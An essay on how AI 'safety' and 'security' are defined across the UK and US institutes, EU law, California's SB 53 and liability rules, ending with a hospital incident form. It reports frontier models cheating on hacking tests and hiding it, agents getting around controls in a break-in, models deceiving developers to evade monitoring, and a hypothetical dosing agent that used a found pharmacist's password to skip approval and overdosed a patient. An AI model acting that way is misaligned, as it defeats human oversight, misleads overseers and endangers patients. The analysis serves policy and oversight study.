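The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. The government also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

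Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, nevertheless said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements are consistent only if the institute had never done much work on bias.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that his department would handle bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. He added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country should not ignore this. The British government's use of "security" therefore includes misalignment, even when there is no human attacker.

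Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, complained that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the risks of using AI in defence. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems before they were ready, and she wanted independent evaluation insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced the new name and an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, in the same press release.

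Experts were also divided in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*. A narrow definition might leave out bias, but Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, warned that rigidly categorizing every problem could backfire. He also doubted the new names would matter much, since he considered earlier efforts largely ineffective.

Nearly two years later, the AI Security Institute is part of the Cabinet Office. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, without using the word "safety" or "security". Its work supports Kyle's letter more than the fear that it would study only criminals and spies. When it tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks in July 2026, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).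 In October, it published technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate models during training (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

The institute's access to models may matter more than its name. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

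### America's institute

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes his complaint that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The statement's list of the centre's tasks does not contain the word "safety".

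The centre was to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems. It would also compare American AI with that of rival countries and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Opposing regulation is a way to promote an industry, which is neither safety nor security in the usual sense.

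MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. The task list partly supports both views, since the centre kept the task of testing for dangerous capabilities but also became the industry's main point of contact in the government.

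The second change came in September 2026, when President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Despite the new name, the tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Developers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies still use "AI".

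CAISSI recently developed DualChem with the company Scale, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISSI is seeking comments until February 22 on how to measure uplift, or how much an AI system adds to what people could do without it. It has also assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and written about agents that cheat on evaluations, so both institutes now study much the same misbehaviour.

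CAISI also helps test frontier models before release. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials closer to the president's staff.

#### Secret tests

A security label can also determine who may see the results. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order frames AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector".

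The order sets up classified tests of how well models can hack. If a model scores above a classified threshold, the government asks participating developers to give it access for up to 30 days before they release the model to selected "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch errors, and proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

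Keeping some of this secret is reasonable, since a detailed hacking test could teach people to hack. But secrecy would be hard to defend for a test of whether the dosing assistant overdoses children, because parents and doctors need the result and publishing it wouldn't help attackers.

### What counts as an incident

Policymakers have used "safety" in conflicting ways. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covered discrimination, with SB 1047, a California bill mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could meet the standards of one document but not the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that lets different groups work together without agreeing on a definition.

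That looseness helps people negotiate, but a company with a deadline for reporting an incident needs to know exactly what counts.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as "an incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

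The definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, so an investigator doesn't have to prove that the system departed from its specification. The health-cost algorithm worked as designed, but similar harm in Europe could qualify if it broke a law against discrimination. The definition also doesn't mention intent, but a thief who copies a model and hurts nobody causes none of the listed harms.

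The system's provider normally makes the report. For AI that is itself a medical device, the device rules cover the reporting of deaths and injuries, and the Act requires a separate report only for breaches of fundamental rights.

In *For Policy's Sake*, a lawyer who works on AI governance at a European company complains that regulators often treat safety and security as one thing. The post classes the EU AI Act's articles on transparency (13) and human oversight (14) as safety, and calls Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, a set of "core AI Security obligations". But Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to cope with ordinary errors and faults, so it covers both safety and security. A hospital that gave the whole article to its security team might never check its AI assistant's accuracy.

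#### The EU code of practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties under Article 55 of the Act. They can show they meet these duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice.

The chapter has separate commitments for safety, which covers what a model does, and security, which covers protecting the model from theft and unauthorised access. This division doesn't depend on intent, because safety measures also have to withstand jailbreaks, which are deliberate attacks.

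The code also fills the gap left by the Act's definition. Its signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days. The wording covers a model that copies out its own weights, so signatories don't have to decide whether the model was an attacker before reporting the incident.

#### California

SB 1047 never became law, but California passed a narrower one, SB 53, in 2025. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. There are four kinds:

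- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

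Stolen weights therefore count as a "safety" incident in California only once somebody gets hurt. By then the thief may have had the model for months. The law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't require them to report every theft.

The fourth kind requires no injury, but it excludes deception that occurs during a test designed to elicit deception. Singhal objects that this definition accounts for only the evaluator and leaves out whoever instructed or deployed the model. The criticism is fair if a report says only that a model deceived its developer. The report should also describe what people had told the model to do.

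The break-in at Hugging Face shows how narrow the list is. The published accounts mention no deaths or injuries, so only the fourth kind could apply unless the damage exceeded $1 billion. OpenAI's agents clearly got around its controls, but METR found little sign that they were hiding from people. A lawyer could therefore reasonably argue that the break-in, which involved hundreds of agents, was not a critical safety incident.

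#### The product liability directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive sets out who pays after someone is hurt. Singhal notes that the directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. A court must find a product either defective or not, and it is defective if it doesn't provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires.

When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. A manufacturer can be liable if a defect results from a missing security update, and that liability isn't reduced if an attacker helped cause the damage. If an intruder uses a vulnerability in the assistant's software to change a dose, the patient can claim full compensation from the supplier, provided the vulnerability made the product defective.

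An "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use also helps the patient, because the court then presumes the product is defective unless the supplier rebuts that presumption. But a flawed specification can also make a product defective. Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The old cancer drug in the earlier example would not become defective when a safer one came out, though doctors might have to stop prescribing it.

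#### Three events under four texts

In this table, the dosing assistant runs on a frontier model to which all four texts apply, and the model's developer has signed the EU code.

| Event | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | Product liability directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model confuses two units and a patient dies | Report | Report within ten days | No report, unless the developer had lost control of the model | Compensation if the product was defective |
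| A thief copies the weights and hurts nobody | No report | Report within five days | No report | No claim |
| The model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring and hurts nobody | No report | No report, unless it causes something else on the list, such as a serious security breach | Report, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | No claim |

Not all of these rules apply yet. California's law took effect in January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The liability directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, so a patient hurt by an older version of the assistant may have to rely on the old rules.

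### One word for both ideas

German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, so a German newspaper could have called the British institute the *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* both before and after its English name changed in February 2025. Readers would have needed the list of subjects the institute had dropped to see that anything had changed.

Engineers avoid the ambiguity by using longer terms. In German, *funktionale Sicherheit* means protection against malfunctions and *Informationssicherheit* means the protection of information. In Chinese, *gongneng anquan* means functional safety and *wangluo anquan* means cybersecurity. When an official uses *anquan* alone, the meaning is still ambiguous.

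China's AI Safety Governance Framework has *anquan* in its Chinese title. The 2024 edition's list of risks from models and algorithms includes bias, unreliable output, adversarial attacks, and theft of model parameters. The official English translation calls all of them "safety risks", so an American reader might expect the document to cover accidents but not theft. The 2025 edition adds another kind of risk, warning that future systems may "pose risks of competing with humanity for control", as quoted by Singhal.

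Zhao worried that having one word for safety and security makes security problems easier to miss. But the Chinese list shows a possible advantage, because officials who write rules for *anquan* are less likely to leave out attacks on the grounds that another department handles "security". In any language, writers can avoid the ambiguity by naming the event, as in "someone steals the model's parameters", which is hard to mistranslate.

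### Have AI developers changed what "safety" means?

Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", which means using established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" for looser practices. They argue that AI developers often use "safety" to mean alignment or capability, and that the familiar terms then suggest a level of assurance nobody has demonstrated. They worry mainly that the military could end up relying on systems that would fail its usual standards.

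According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies now both measure risk and set the limit on it, citing a race with China as the reason for haste. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr thought a technologist's job in a democracy ended with measuring a risk, and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, because people already accepted about that much risk in everyday life.

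Developers can reply that the older methods don't fit general-purpose models. An engineer who assesses a boiler's shut-off valve starts with its function and lists the ways it can fail. Nobody can list everything that people will ask a chatbot to do, and a model might behave differently when it detects a test. Some new methods are therefore necessary.

The reply explains why developers need new methods, but not why those methods should have the old names. If a company can't say how often its model will cause a given harm, it can publish its test results without calling them a safety case. The reply is also much weaker once somebody uses the model for a particular purpose. The hospital knows the assistant drafts doses for adult inpatients, so it can list hazards, estimate injury rates and set a limit in the traditional way. The same applies to an army that wants a model to select targets.

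Khlaaf and West go too far when they reject average human performance as a benchmark for defence systems and for AI that automates human work. They are right that AI fails in different ways from people. But if a hospital's alternative to AI is its doctors, leaving them out of the comparison could get patients hurt. The hospital can make that comparison and still set a separate limit for the AI.

### A short incident form

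The device authority, the cybersecurity authority and a court will each apply their own definition. The hospital can't choose one for everyone, but it can record the facts they all need.

Suppose the agent with the stolen password approved 600 of its own drafts over a weekend. One was dangerous, and a 70-kilogram patient received 770 milligrams of a drug instead of 350. The hospital's form has four entries, and staff may write "unknown" in any of them.

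| Entry | What to record | The password case |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Who suffered harm and how badly, including hazards that hurt nobody | One patient spent three days in intensive care and recovered. The other 599 drafts reached the wards without a pharmacist's check, but a later review found them safe. |
| Departure from specification | Which specification, and how the system departed from it | The agent broke the rule that a pharmacist approves every dose. It followed the instruction to get urgent doses approved quickly. The draft was more than twice the standard dose and carried no warning, which the hospital's rules forbid. |
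| Intent | Who wanted or foresaw the harm, and the evidence | Nobody at the hospital or the supplier wanted it, and the login records show no outsider. The agent's notes describe the pharmacist's check as slow, but don't mention hurting anyone. In March, the IT team had warned about passwords in shared files. |
| Breached protection | Which safeguard failed, and how | The agent used a pharmacist's login to get past her approval step. It found her password in a file that it had permission to read. |

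The supplier can see from the second entry that the hospital's instructions conflicted. The March warning belongs under intent because it made the exposed password a known fault, and the hospital's managers will have to explain why they left it in place.

The entries have to stay separate because the others can't be inferred from a blank in one. If a thief copied the model's weights, the hospital would write "none so far" under severity and "none" under departure from specification, but the last entry would still record a serious problem.

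Staff should date each entry and add corrections without deleting the original.
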